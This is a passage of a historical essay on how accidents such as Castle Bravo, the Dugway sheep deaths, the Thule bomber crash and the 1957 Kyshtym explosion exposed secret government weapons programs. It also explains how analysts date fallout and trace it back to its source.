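# Accidents that exposed secret state programs, from Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk to Chernobyl

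## How an accident can give away a secret program

Governments have run weapons plants and laboratories in secret and kept quiet about serious accidents at both. Some of these secrets came out because radioactive material or anthrax escaped and nobody could recover it. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym. In 1979 anthrax killed people downwind of a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In 1986 radioactive dust from a wrecked reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, set off alarms in Sweden before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

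Here, a hidden program means an activity that a government or company runs and conceals from outsiders who are entitled to know about it or keen to know. An involuntary leak is matter, energy or information that escapes from a hidden program against its owner's will. This excludes insiders who choose to talk, such as to a journalist, because the question is what escapes from a program when everyone in it keeps quiet.

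Outsiders can also learn about a secret program without an accident. A defector can describe it, and a spy inside it can pass on its papers. A state can use its own satellites, aircraft, sensors and intercepted messages without anyone's permission, and arms-control specialists call these tools national technical means. Inspectors can visit sites with access that the host state has agreed to. In the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study of how outsiders could check a state's declared stocks, a committee judged human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of bombs. It rated technical means poorly for this purpose, mainly because it is hard to know where to look. A bomb in an ordinary warehouse gives off neutrons and gamma rays, but instruments detect them only within about 100 meters, and shielding easily blocks them.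 The committee thought discovery by technical means unlikely "barring a severe accident".

Recruiting a spy or aiming a camera usually requires already suspecting a place, but a cloud from an accident can reach people who suspected nothing. The line between a leak and ordinary surveillance is not perfectly clear, though, because a working reactor's heat also escapes against its owner's wishes. A reactor that makes plutonium for roughly ten bombs a year puts out some 250 megawatts of heat, by the National Research Council's estimate, and infrared satellites can see it. This gives the reactor a strong signature, meaning a measurable trace that points to one kind of activity. A centrifuge plant enriching uranium for about as many bombs has a faint signature when running normally, since it draws only some 300 kilowatts and could pass for a large commercial building.

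### What has to happen for a leak to expose anything

An accident can give away a secret program only if four conditions hold. First, some material must escape. Second, it must travel beyond the site and still be detectable. Third, someone outside must be taking measurements or fall ill. Fourth, someone must trace the material to a source.

Any one of these can fail without the others. Wind may carry a cloud over empty country, or over a town where nobody owns a detector. People have often installed detectors for an unrelated purpose, such as protecting the staff of a power station. Illness can reveal an accident without detectors, but a doctor has to recognize it.

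Attribution means identifying which site released a substance and what work was being done there. It can take much longer than detecting the release. A ward full of anthrax patients proves that the germ was present, but it could have come from tainted meat or a military laboratory. Radioactive dust is easier to attribute because radioactive atoms decay at known rates.

### Reading age and origin from fallout

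A radionuclide is a radioactive form of an element. Its half-life is the time in which half the atoms in a sample decay, which is about eight days for iodine-131 and about thirty years for cesium-137. Activity is the rate of decay. One becquerel is one decay per second, and one curie, the older unit, is 37 billion decays per second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. Cold War documents tend to give large releases in curies, while modern monitoring stations may report tiny fractions of a becquerel per cubic meter of air.

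Two radionuclides with different half-lives make a clock. Fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, produces both cerium-141 (half-life about 32.5 days) and cerium-144 (about 285 days). Suppose it makes equal numbers of atoms of each, which is nearly true for uranium-235. At the start the cerium-141 is then 8.8 times as active, because it decays that much faster. Its lead halves about every 37 days:

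activity of cerium-141 ÷ activity of cerium-144 = 8.8 × 2^(−t/37), where t is the age in days.

A laboratory that finds a ratio of 4.4 between the two isotopes can date the fission to 37 days earlier, while a ratio of 2.2 means 74 days. The result does not depend on how much dust the filter caught or how much the wind thinned the cloud, since thinning affects both isotopes equally. Rain and soil chemistry also do little to separate them because they are the same element.

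American navy scientists tried out this pair, along with yttrium-91, in 1948. As Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recalled in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), they treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from household cisterns in the Virgin Islands, let the particles settle and separated the radionuclides in the sludge. The proportions matched fallout from Operation Sandstone, a series of American bomb tests in the Pacific that spring. The navy classified the report Top Secret, and the two men who wrote it could not read it until their clearances came through.

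Ratios of fission products also help distinguish a bomb from other sources. A bomb makes its fission products in an instant, so every pair should give the same date. A reactor makes them over months, during which the short-lived ones decay, so different pairs give different dates. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* calls these dates "radioactive birthdays".

To find where the dust was released, an analyst calculates a back-trajectory, the path the air took to reach the filter that caught the dust. The analyst starts with the filter's position and height and the hour it caught the dust, uses the wind there to work out where the air was a few hours earlier, and repeats. Errors accumulate at each step, and winds at different heights blow in different directions, so tracing the air back a week usually identifies a region rather than a point. The path alone doesn't show where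 along it the dust entered the air, but if the isotopes date the release, the analyst knows how far back to trace the path.

### The first Soviet bomb test, 1949

The detection of the first Soviet atomic bomb used all of this, but unlike in the accidents, the people who caught the debris had been waiting for it. The Soviet Union tested the bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified American papers, they did not know that the United States had any system for detecting a nuclear test.

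That system was barely two years old. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a banker newly appointed to the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a foreign test and learned that nobody was. In September Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. Many experts expected it to fail. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the first American bombs, thought that debris from a high-altitude explosion would be too fine and too sparse to catch. But during the Sandstone tests, aircraft filters collected usable fission products thousands of miles away. By the spring of 1949 an interim network was running routinely, with about 1,300 employees, according to a 1966 article by Northrup and Rock in the CIA's classified journal. Doyle Northrup had been the network's technical director.

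On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper's radioactivity measured 85 counts a minute, above the alarm level of 50. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes had explained the previous 111.

Identifying the source took most of the month. On 9 September the director of the CIA, Hillenkoetter (1949), still listed four possibilities in *Report of Surveillance*: an atomic explosion in Asia, volcanic activity in Asia or north of Japan, stray gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant. The volcano was a serious possibility because one had erupted in the northern Japanese islands the day before the flight. The last explanation was wrong in 1949, but it would have fit the Kyshtym accident fairly well eight years later.

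More samples narrowed the list. Northrup and Rock counted 92 special flights by 16 September, which brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The Americans also warned the British that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. Britain's next sampling flight was scheduled for 14 September, and Burr points out that the British might have missed important evidence without the warning. Meanwhile the navy was collecting rain from a clean aluminum roof of a thousand square feet on Kodiak Island, Alaska. The rain held far more debris than the filter the navy examined from the air force's first flights. Friedman and colleagues remembered tens of thousands of counts a minute from the Kodiak samples and only a few from the filter. They had asked for $80,000 to build a rain network, while the air force wanted $32 million to fly its filters.

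The navy's isotope ratios showed that the fission happened no earlier than about 24 August. The US Weather Bureau traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab, the air force's contractor, with a much more precise estimate of midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was only an hour off. On 22 September, the air force's chief of staff still gave a range of 26 to 29 August in a letter to the secretary of defense, so the government was not yet relying on a single hour.

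The analysts also concluded from the mix of plutonium and uranium in the debris that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A reactor accident remained conceivable until after the public announcement, when chemists purified plutonium from the Kodiak rain and found a composition that fitted an explosion and ruled out an accident. Analysts then rechecked sound recordings that had seemed useless and found weak signals at two stations, which apparently fixed the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes.

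### What comes out, and when

A leak can expose an event, a site, or the purpose of the work there without exposing all three. In 1949 the debris quickly showed that a bomb had exploded, and it revealed a good deal about the purpose of the work, down to the type of bomb. It was much less useful for locating the site. The isotopes and winds indicated Asia, and sound gave a closer location. Nothing in the debris led to the plant that had made the plutonium. In a disease outbreak, the town may be obvious from the start while the purpose of a laboratory there remains in dispute for years.

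It also helps to distinguish three dates. First outside knowledge usually comes when a foreign intelligence service finds out, public exposure when anyone can read about the program, and official admission when its owner confirms it. For the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, the first two dates were close together. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) reports that American intelligence confirmed the test to President Harry Truman on 21 September. Truman told the public two days later in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (Truman, 1949). The gap might have been longer, because some officials wanted a few more days for analysis until word came that a rumor of the test was about to become public. The Soviet Union replied without admitting to a test and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

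The dates can be decades apart because the people who learn first often have reasons to say nothing. An intelligence service wants to protect its methods. Truman's announcement gave no details of the test, not even an estimated date, and in 2008 the CIA was still refusing to release much of its paperwork on the subject. The secrecy kept the method from the public, but Moscow, Burr notes, had learned of it from spies at the British embassy. The result did not reach everyone even within the government. Three days before Truman's announcement, one CIA office circulated a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The state running the secret program may have to admit to a broken treaty or a poisoned district, and it has little reason to do so while outsiders are still arguing about the evidence.

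### What inspectors could see

Treaties offered a limited way to learn such things without an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs nuclear safeguards, which are checks that states do not use civil nuclear material for weapons. Under the standard agreement, its inspectors audit records, measure material, and fit seals and cameras. They may routinely inspect only points where nuclear material should be present or pass through. The agency may carry out a special inspection if it finds a state's explanations unsatisfactory. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives inspectors access to all buildings on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples beyond declared locations.

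As of mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the Additional Protocol. The agency reported more than 3,000 field checks for 2024. Yet for 31 states with the standard agreement but no protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. According to a 2026 European Union statement, the agency had ruled out undeclared nuclear work in 75 of the states with both and was still evaluating 63. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and the United States, open only selected facilities, under voluntary offers. IAEA inspectors therefore had no right during the Cold War to enter the plants where Soviet and American workers made plutonium for bombs.

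The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but it set up no body to check compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI (reproduced in United Nations, 2004). The complaint should include "all possible evidence", so the accuser has to find its own proof, and the Soviet Union held a veto in the council. Members began negotiating a binding protocol in the 1990s to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The convention still had no formal verification in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A working group with compliance and verification on its agenda has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

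## American secrets exposed by accident, 1954 to 1968

Accidents also exposed some American secrets, including the type of hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954, a nerve agent test in Utah in 1968, and bomber flights over Greenland that ended in a crash the same year. Each time, officials denied something true or withheld part of the story. The denials were hard to sustain because reporters, independent scientists and elected politicians could keep asking questions, though in two of the cases they did so for more than 25 years.

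### The Lucky Dragon, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The Americans had declared a danger zone around the atoll, so the testing was publicly known, but the bomb's design was secret. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, more than two and a half times what scientists had expected. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Castle Bravo* (2017).

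An unexpected shift in the wind carried the debris over people. *The Bravo Accident* lists 239 Marshall Islanders with significant exposure, along with 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon. The doctors who studied the islanders had orders to discuss the work only with people who needed to know. The islanders and the servicemen stayed under American control, but the fishermen sailed home to Japan.

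The crew reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March, ill and with ash still on the boat. Japanese reporters worked out what had happened to them, according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations, and the press called the ash "ashes of death". Health officials in Osaka telephoned Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist at the city's medical university, about tuna from the catch. Nishiwaki wrote to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, who had pressed in 1947 for a way to detect foreign tests. He got no answer, according to The Friday Times' *The Lucky Dragon*, and the American government refused to disclose what the fallout contained, citing national security. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died.

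On 31 March Strauss admitted that the fish in the boat's hold were contaminated but denied that the contamination went any further. *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* quotes him as saying of the stories of widely contaminated tuna that "the facts do not confirm them". He also said the boat was "well within the danger zone", though historians generally place it outside.

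The American refusal to describe the fallout achieved little, because the Japanese had the ash. A University of Tokyo laboratory under the chemist Kenjiro Kimura began analyzing it on 18 March and had identified about 30 radionuclides by May, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*. One was uranium-237. This isotope typically forms when very fast neutrons, such as those from fusion, strike ordinary uranium, according to an abstract in the program of iCHSTM (2013), a congress of historians of science. Its presence in the ash was a clue to what had happened inside the bomb.

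Nishiwaki took the results to Europe that summer and spoke at more than twenty places in ten countries. In August, at a university in Belgium, he gave a memo to Joseph Rotblat, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. Rotblat concluded that the weapon had worked in three stages, with fission setting off fusion, which caused more fission. Such a bomb releases huge amounts of radioactive material, which helped to explain the heavy fallout. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents and photos tell how Japanese physicist conveyed information* confirms that uranium-237 was a basis for his reasoning.

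American analysts had identified the type of the first Soviet bomb from its debris in much the same way, but they had needed a fleet of aircraft to collect the debris, and only people with clearances could see the results. Kimura's group used ash from a fishing boat, and Nishiwaki described their findings in lectures that anyone could attend.

For the accident, the three dates all fall in March 1954: Japanese doctors and reporters knew within days of the boat's return, the public learned almost at once, and Strauss made his partial admission at the end of the month. The type of bomb took longer. Kimura had the key evidence by May 1954, and Rotblat published his conclusion in 1955, ahead of any official American confirmation. What the accident exposed was thus mainly the nature of the weapon and how far its fallout could spread, since the site was already public. The outcry that followed added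 to the pressure for a ban on nuclear tests, as the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes. (The archive is a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents.)

Soviet weapons scientists were also interested in the fallout. In August 1955 Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, reached the same general conclusion as Rotblat from fallout data. He could have read Rotblat's conclusion in print by then, so the leak's value to Soviet intelligence is uncertain. Its value to the public depended on where the boat docked, because a government that controlled the port, the newspapers and the laboratories could have impounded the ash and sent the crew to a closed hospital.

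### The sheep near Dugway, 1968

Dugway Proving Ground, in the Utah desert, was the US Army's largest base for testing chemical and biological weapons. On 14 March 1968 sheep began to collapse and die in Skull Valley, about 27 miles away, and some 6,000 were eventually dead or dying. Bill Pitt, a local law officer, remembered a phone call telling him that the army had been testing nerve gas, so local people had a good idea of the cause almost immediately.

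The army said it had run no recent hazardous tests and was "definitely not responsible", according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024). The denial lasted a week, until Frank Moss, a Democratic senator from Utah, released a Pentagon document on 21 March. It showed that a jet had sprayed the nerve agent VX over the proving ground on 13 March, the day before the sheep fell ill. According to Axios, the Pentagon had let the document out by mistake. Ranchers complained that the false denial had deprived them of the chance to treat their animals.

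The circumstances pointed to the test as the cause of the sheep's deaths, although knowing that it had taken place did not prove this, and the army suggested insecticide instead. Woolf (1998) reported in *Army*, a front-page story in The Salt Lake Tribune, that one of the jet's tanks had malfunctioned, so the jet kept spraying as it climbed. The wind later turned and could have carried the spray over the herds.

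The chemical evidence was stronger. The National Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, a federal health laboratory, tested water, forage, and the blood and livers of dead sheep, and compared them with a sample of the agent. The laboratory said the results could "only be attributed to the same chemical", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*. This was hard to dismiss because the laboratory had no stake in Dugway's reputation and the army itself had supplied the sample.

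The army's own scientists privately reached much the same view. In 1970 researchers at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland described the evidence of nerve agent in snow and grass from the area as "incontrovertible". They could not calculate the exact dose but thought it might have been large enough to kill the sheep. Two years later an Edgewood experiment contradicted the insecticide theory. Sheep that ate grass contaminated with VX showed exactly the symptoms seen in Skull Valley, while those that ate grass contaminated with common insecticides did not.

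The army stamped the 1970 report confidential. It declassified the report in 1978, but apparently no one outside the military saw it until Woolf's newspaper obtained a copy and published the findings twenty years later.

The army never fully admitted responsibility. In April 1968 the Defense Department conceded that the evidence "points to the Army's involvement in the death of the sheep", but said too many questions remained to assign blame. Brigadier General William Stone's investigation ran to more than 1,000 pages and, according to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026), acknowledged probable traces of nerve agent where the sheep died. Almost thirty years later, Dugway's commander told Woolf that the army "did not, and still doesn't, accept responsibility", although it had paid for the sheep. Smithsonian magazine reports that one rancher, who owned 90 percent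 of the affected animals, was paid $376,685, which is hard to reconcile with the total settlement of $1 million reported in Deseret News' *Nerve gas likely caused lifelong ills* (1994).

The Deseret News also used army records to challenge the claim that the spray had harmed no people. The records showed that families in Skull Valley had fallen ill that week with what they thought was flu. Scientists the newspaper consulted thought slight exposure could have caused the symptoms, but army doctors had reported no sign of exposure in 1968.

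The dead sheep exposed a single test at a site that was already on the map, and its neighbors knew its general purpose. Much of what the public learned about the wider program came afterward from politicians and reporters, few of them at first from Utah. The military was the state's largest employer, and the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh found officials there worried that too many questions might make the army move the base. People in Washington were more willing to ask questions. *Congress Should Examine Biological Warfare Tests*, a column in The Washington Post on 30 March 1968, was already calling for Congress to look into the secret experiments.

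In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, saw an NBC documentary about the sheep and began to investigate. He prompted hearings, starting in May, that revealed the size of the chemical weapons program. They also revealed that the military had been disposing of old weapons by sinking ships loaded with them. The Pentagon admitted that it had also tested nerve agents and mustard gas in the open air in Maryland and Alabama.

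#### The sheep and the 1969 review

President Richard Nixon's administration began its own review of chemical and biological weapons at about the same time. It is difficult to say how much the sheep deaths influenced that decision. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a study on 30 April 1969, with future criticism in mind, according to the National Security Archive. In May, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that a study was needed partly because of "increasing public concern". *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), which then ordered the study, covered subjects from the military threat to public relations but did not mention Dugway.

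McCarthy's hearings also can't explain Laird's request, since they began in May, after he had made it. The documentary and the original news coverage could have played a part, but the administration was also facing anger over tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. In July, while the review was under way, a nerve gas weapon leaked at an American base on Okinawa and injured 24 people, and the press quickly connected the leak with the sheep.

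A military procurement act approved on 19 November limited the transport and open-air testing of lethal chemical agents, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Woolf writes that worldwide publicity about the sheep contributed to the end of open-air chemical tests. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the sheep had died from a chemical weapon, and the United States kept its chemical arsenal. The accident therefore probably helped put chemical and biological weapons on the agenda, while other considerations decided which of them Nixon gave up.

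### The bomber at Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire over Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on sea ice about seven and a half miles from the American air base at Thule. Six of the seven crew members survived. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Greenland was Danish territory, and Denmark's declared policy since 1957 had been to allow no nuclear weapons on its soil.

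The Pentagon announced the next day that the plane had carried nuclear weapons. It would have had trouble hiding this for long, because about a thousand Danes worked at Thule and journalists were on their way. The announcement raised the awkward question of why the plane had been there. Danish ministers responded within hours that Greenland had no nuclear weapons and that planes carrying them could not fly over it, except perhaps to land in an emergency. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published history, American officials understood Danish policy very differently.

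Denmark was to vote on 23 January, and the American embassy in Copenhagen was anxious. It urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule and was not on a routine flight there. This was untrue. Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* explains that the plane had been circling the base on purpose. The United States kept an armed bomber there around the clock to watch Thule's missile-warning radar, so that commanders would know at once if a Soviet attack had destroyed it. Other bombers crossed Greenland with nuclear weapons at least twice a day, as part of a program to keep some of the force safe in the air.

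The Danish government wanted help calming the public. On 26 January its ambassador, Torben Rønne, met John Leddy, an assistant secretary of state. According to the State Department's *Danish Government Request for Public Information on Thule Flights* (1968), Rønne asked whether the Americans could say that the B-52s people had seen were radar planes, or otherwise show that Thule's operations involved no atomic weapons.

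Leddy replied the next day by handing Rønne a text, printed as the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, which recounted a secret exchange from 1957. The American ambassador had asked H. C. Hansen, then prime minister, whether Denmark wished to know before the United States brought nuclear weapons to Greenland. Hansen answered in a note that he called informal and personal, with one copy for each side. He wrote that he saw no need to comment, since the Americans had presented no concrete plan and had not asked for Denmark's view. He did not object, and he insisted that there should never be any publicity. The text also confirmed that bombers with nuclear weapons had flown over Greenland "from time to time".

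Officials had foreseen such an accident. After a nuclear-armed B-52 crashed in Maryland in January 1964, the Danish official responsible for Greenland and the American ambassador discussed what to do if one crashed near Thule and members of the Danish parliament asked difficult questions. The ambassador proposed a statement saying that American activities served the defense of the free world and had Denmark's full cooperation. The Danish official did not object, and they took the matter no further.

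The air force responded to the crash by taking the nuclear weapons off its airborne bombers the following day, which ended the armed flights. On 31 January the State Department's intelligence chief warned in *Implications of the B-52 Crash for US-Scandinavian Military Arrangements* (Hughes, 1968) that Scandinavian governments might demand formal assurances. On 8 February the Danish parliament instructed the government to obtain "absolute guarantees". This pressure led the United States to promise in May not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over it without Danish consent. But the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) shows that the two governments also secretly agreed, without parliament's knowledge, that the weapons could be brought into Greenland during a defense emergency.

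#### How the consent came out

The story that the plane had been diverted lasted until the 1990s. The documents that disproved it came out under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and challenge a refusal in court. In 1993 and 1994 Denmark repeatedly refused requests for its own papers on the subject from Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons researcher, so Danes learned about their government's secret largely from US records.

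In June 1995, under pressure from the disclosures, the Danish government gave parliament a four-page report. According to Kristensen's *Denmark's Thulegate* (2004), it concluded that the flights had taken place, that the Americans had acted in good faith, and that Hansen had in effect given them permission by keeping silent. On 29 June the foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, assured reporters that there had been no atomic weapons in Greenland, by which he meant on the ground. Two weeks later he had to retract this, because the American government had written to say that there had been. The Copenhagen Post's *Broken Arrow meets Erin Brockovich in Thulegate at chemotherapists now* (2016) puts the number of weapons at around 50 and gives much of the credit for the disclosures to a persistent journalist named Brink.

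The government then opened its files to a research institute, which reported in 1997 that Denmark had run a double policy in the 1960s, publicly banning nuclear weapons while secretly accepting them. Kristensen's *The investigation* calls this the report's most profound finding but criticizes the report's limits. The researchers' mandate ended at the 1968 crash, which excluded the sensitive issue of nuclear weapons on American warships visiting Danish ports.

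The crash at Thule became known right away and raised strong suspicions about the purpose of the flights. The base itself was well known. It is hard to say when outsiders first learned of the flights, because Danish officials had long known that B-52s passed overhead and that some, presumably armed, had made emergency landings. Rønne had certainly been informed in writing by 27 January 1968. The public got proof in the early 1990s, and official admission followed in 1995. Plutonium on the ice proved that one armed bomber had crashed, but documents were needed to establish how often such bombers flew and that a prime minister had allowed the flights.

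In November 2008, even after a large release of documents, the BBC mistakenly reported that the Americans had abandoned a nuclear bomb under the ice, and media around the world repeated the story. After a debate in parliament, the Danish foreign minister asked for an independent study of the American records. In *The Marshal's Baton*, Christensen (2009) concluded that there was no missing bomb, and found that the claim was old and rested on much the same papers that Danish journalists had used in 2000. An early report from the crash site had found convincing evidence that at least three of the four bombs had detonated, which left some doubt about the fourth. But the BBC's named witness, a former weapons designer, had spoken only of missing components, which others took to mean a missing bomb.

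## The Kyshtym explosion and who knew of it, 1957 to 1975

Mayak, a plant in the southern Ural Mountains that started up in 1948, made the plutonium for the Soviet bomb that the Americans detected in 1949. Its workers lived nearby in a closed city code-named Chelyabinsk-40, now called Ozyorsk. The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the city did not appear on maps until 1989, so the 1957 accident took its name from Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map. Mayak still operates, and many scientists suspect that an unacknowledged radioactive release occurred there in 2017.

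Mayak's reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium. A chemical plant then dissolved the fuel in acid and extracted the plutonium, leaving liquid waste so radioactive that it heated itself. The government's hurry to build bombs exposed the staff to high doses of radiation, which averaged around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. (The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, and about 1,000 milligrays in a short time can cause radiation sickness.) The plant also poured waste into the Techa, a small river. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* counts 41 villages downstream in 1950, with 23,500 inhabitants.

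### How the tank exploded

By 1957 the most radioactive waste went into steel tanks of about 300 cubic meters each, which stood in concrete-lined trenches a little over a mile from the chemical plant. The tanks needed constant cooling, but their design made it impossible to repair broken cooling equipment. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin recount in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (1995) that the cooling equipment on one tank developed a fault in 1956 and the staff shut it down. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and the tank stood uncooled for more than a year.

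Water evaporated from the waste and left sodium nitrate and sodium acetate, two salts from the chemical process. On 29 September 1957 a spark from a faulty measuring instrument detonated them.

The dried salts were explosive because they contained both a fuel and a supply of oxygen. Hot sodium nitrate gives off oxygen as it breaks down, and the acetate burns in it. Kabakchi and colleagues heated small samples and found that the reaction began at about 370 to 385°C. From the heat it produced, they estimated that 30 tons of dried salts would explode with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tons of TNT. An earlier estimate was 5 to 10 tons. They also calculated how high such an explosion would throw the waste:

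height in kilometers = 0.85 × W^0.2, where W is the force in tons of TNT.

Doubling the force raises the cloud by only about 15 percent, so all these estimates put its top between about 1 and 1.4 kilometers. That height affects who could have detected it. The first Soviet atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful, and an American plane caught its debris at 18,000 feet, or about 5.5 kilometers. The Kyshtym cloud stayed low and left a trail about 300 kilometers long to the northeast, while the nearest foreign border was well over a thousand kilometers away. Debris from the many bomb tests of those years would also have made a faint trace from Mayak hard to pick out. None of the reports on the accident that the CIA released in 1977 mentions radioactive debris collected abroad.

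### How much escaped, and whom it reached

The explosion threw out 70 to 80 tons of waste containing about 20 million curies of radioactivity. According to Kabakchi and colleagues, about 90 percent of it fell close to the tank, and the other 2 million curies traveled with the cloud. Some accounts treat the whole amount as a release into the atmosphere. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, for example, gives the release as 740 million billion becquerels, which equals 20 million curies. Much of the radioactivity came from short-lived radionuclides such as cerium-144, so it declined quickly in the first few years. Strontium-90, with a half-life of about 29 years, remained a problem for much longer.

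The size of the contaminated area depends on the contamination threshold used. Kabakchi and colleagues put it at 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometers, counting all land with more than a tenth of a curie per square kilometer. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* gives only about 400 square miles, or 1,000 square kilometers, presumably for just the most contaminated land. About 270,000 people lived in the larger area, according to an article by Thomas Rabl on the Environment & Society Portal. The authorities evacuated more than 11,000 of them from over 20 villages.

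Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and the highest are based on rumor. In 1958 Soviet citizens abroad told American intelligence that scores of people had died. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who traveled through the area in 1960 and later emigrated to Israel, heard that the explosion had killed or injured perhaps hundreds of people. Popular accounts often give 200 deaths from radiation sickness, usually without citing medical records.

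A registry follows the health of villagers exposed to radiation along the Techa River. Epidemiologists have linked around 50 cancer deaths among them to radiation. But nearly all the radioactive waste entered the river before 1957, so these deaths provide little evidence about the explosion's effects.

The best evidence of how the fallout affected residents is a set of estimated doses. Residents of the worst-hit villages, whom the authorities moved within ten days, received 650 to 1,300 milligrays. Those who left within 250 days received 50 to 270 milligrays. These doses could have made some people ill in the nearest villages, which had about a thousand inhabitants, but they are hard to reconcile with hundreds of quick deaths among residents. The estimates do not cover the workers and soldiers who cleaned up the site.

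### The concealment

On the evening of the explosion, people in the region saw bluish-violet colors in the sky, which local newspapers attributed to the northern lights. Within days, officials ordered peasants to slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plow up their fields. They evacuated the nearest villages first and demolished them. Residents of other villages waited eight months or more, and the last left almost two years after the explosion. The authorities gave no reason for any of this, but Rabl thinks everyone in the district could guess that something had gone badly wrong at Mayak.

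Accounts that later reached the CIA describe what people there could see. One informant knew of villages that the authorities had burned down, letting the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. Health inspectors checked the peasants' food at the entrance to the Chelyabinsk market. In August 1960 the same man went to help with the harvest on a state farm near the Techa. He saw signs forbidding people to drink the water, and a ditch about a meter deep with posters marking the land beyond it as polluted.

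Unlike the crew of the Lucky Dragon, people around Chelyabinsk had no free press or independent laboratory to turn to. So the government could keep the accident out of print even though many witnesses still lived in the area.

The Soviet government also needed a lasting reason to keep people off the land. In 1968 it declared part of the contaminated area a nature reserve and banned unauthorized entry. By then, scientists had set up a research station there, which Brown calls the world's first outdoor laboratory of its kind. They studied how to clean the soil and grow safe food, partly to prepare for surviving a nuclear war. Their published papers later helped outsiders reconstruct the accident.

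### What reached the West

A Copenhagen newspaper reported in April 1958 that Soviet nuclear weapons tests had led to a "catastrophic accident". It linked the accident to the Soviet decision in March to suspend testing, according to *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. An Austrian newspaper came closer to the truth in 1959 with accounts of a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed report of a major reactor accident. None of these reports led to a public investigation.

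The CIA's first known report of the explosion, dated 23 May 1958, records accounts from Soviet employees and visitors at the world's fair in Brussels. They spoke "independently but consistently" of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province, and they described it as common knowledge throughout the Soviet Union. This report and several later ones appear in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file, *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

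| Date of CIA report | When the accident supposedly happened | What informants described |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion, with several score dead |
| 4 March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An accident at an atomic plant, and food shops closed in the city of Kamensk-Uralsky |
| 5 August 1959 | Before June 1959 | Contaminated soil and the resettlement of several places |
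| 16 February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion that wrecked part of a nuclear plant at Kyshtym |
| 5 and 21 December 1961 | 1960 or 1961 | A huge explosion, red dust on the trees, and a hospital full of burned patients |

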